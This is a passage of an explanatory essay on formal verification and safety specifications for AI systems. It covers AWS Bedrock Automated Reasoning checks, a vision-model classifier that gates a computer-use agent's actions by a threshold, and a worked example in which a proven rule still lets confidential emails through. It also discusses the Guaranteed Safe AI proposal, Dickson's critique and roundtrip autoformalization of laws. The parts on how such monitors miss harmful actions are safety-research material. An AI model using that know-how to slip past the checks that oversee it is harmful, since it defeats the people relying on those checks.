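AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims the right to submit homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service may approve the claim. It will probably list the fake note among the parts it could not translate, but it only reports its findings, so the application has to check for the warning and act on it. Adding a `noteIsGenuine` variable would solve only part of the problem,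 because most students with fake notes do not admit it and someone would have to contact the doctor.

The truth of some propositions can't be looked up in a record. The rule that an agent must never take a harmful action is easy to write as G ¬harm, but a person or a classifier (a program trained to sort cases into categories) has to decide whether each action is harmful. That person or classifier serves as the labelling function from the parcel robot's case.

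*Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) shows how a classifier can do this for an agent that operates a computer. Before any action that would change something, a model that can interpret images receives the task, the proposed action, the current screen and the earlier actions. It answers "yes" or "no" to whether the action should go ahead. The software blocks the action if the probability of "no" reaches a threshold, θ. Lowering θ stops more unacceptable actions but also blocks more acceptable ones. The designers set θ using example cases, so part of the specification is a number that depends on those examples.

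Suppose an agent must never send confidential information by email. It writes 10,000 emails, 100 of which are confidential, and a classifier flags 95% of the confidential emails and 2% of the rest. If the agent sends only unflagged emails, a verifier can prove that it obeys the rule "never send an email that the classifier flags". The proof is correct, but the agent still sends five confidential emails and blocks 198 harmless ones, because the rule depends on the classifier's labels rather than the contents of the emails, which are what the user cares about.

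### Guaranteed Safe AI

The same difficulty arises on a larger scale in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposes giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees based on three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects the world. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model. The paper treats building each component as an unsolved technical problem.

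A safety specification for an AI that runs a power grid might forbid blackouts of more than an hour, but a plan with a 50-minute blackout every day would satisfy it. A ban on all interruptions would be too strict, because engineers sometimes have to cut the power to make repairs. Experts could write the specification, or a program could learn it from people's judgements or draft it from existing laws and safety standards. AI could make drafting much cheaper and search for plans that satisfy a draft but look dangerous. People would still have to decide whether those plans were acceptable.

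Andrew Dickson (2024) argues against this approach in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He writes that proofs work on systems with a complete set of symbolic rules, which physics, chemistry and biology lack. Even if they had one, it would be very hard to measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove anything strong about the real world. He objects mainly to the world model, but the objection also affects the specification. A rule against releasing poisonous substances needs a proposition that is true of exactly the substances that would poison someone, and defining it requires much of the biology that Dickson considers out of reach.

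The proposal's definition partly answers this objection, because it claims a guarantee only relative to the world model, and that guarantee may limit the probability of harm rather than rule harm out. It still leaves "poisonous" undefined. The objection is weaker for narrow systems. An insulin pump's specification can limit the dose per hour, which the pump can measure, although doctors still have to choose the limit.

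Clark Barrett, one of the proposal's co-authors, has also worked on checking formal versions of written laws. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett have a language model translate a legal rule into logic, translate the logic back into English, and then formalise that English version. A solver checks whether the two formal versions are equivalent. If they differ, the method tries to find and repair the step that went wrong. The researchers tested it on Texas laws on transport and on parks and wildlife.

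As with Clover, agreement does not prove that the formal version is right, and here a vague word can pass through every step unchanged. If a law forbids reckless driving, the model can turn "reckless" into a proposition called `isReckless`, turn that back into "reckless", and then write `isReckless` again. The two formulas match, but a car that must obey them still needs a way to tell whether its driving is reckless.
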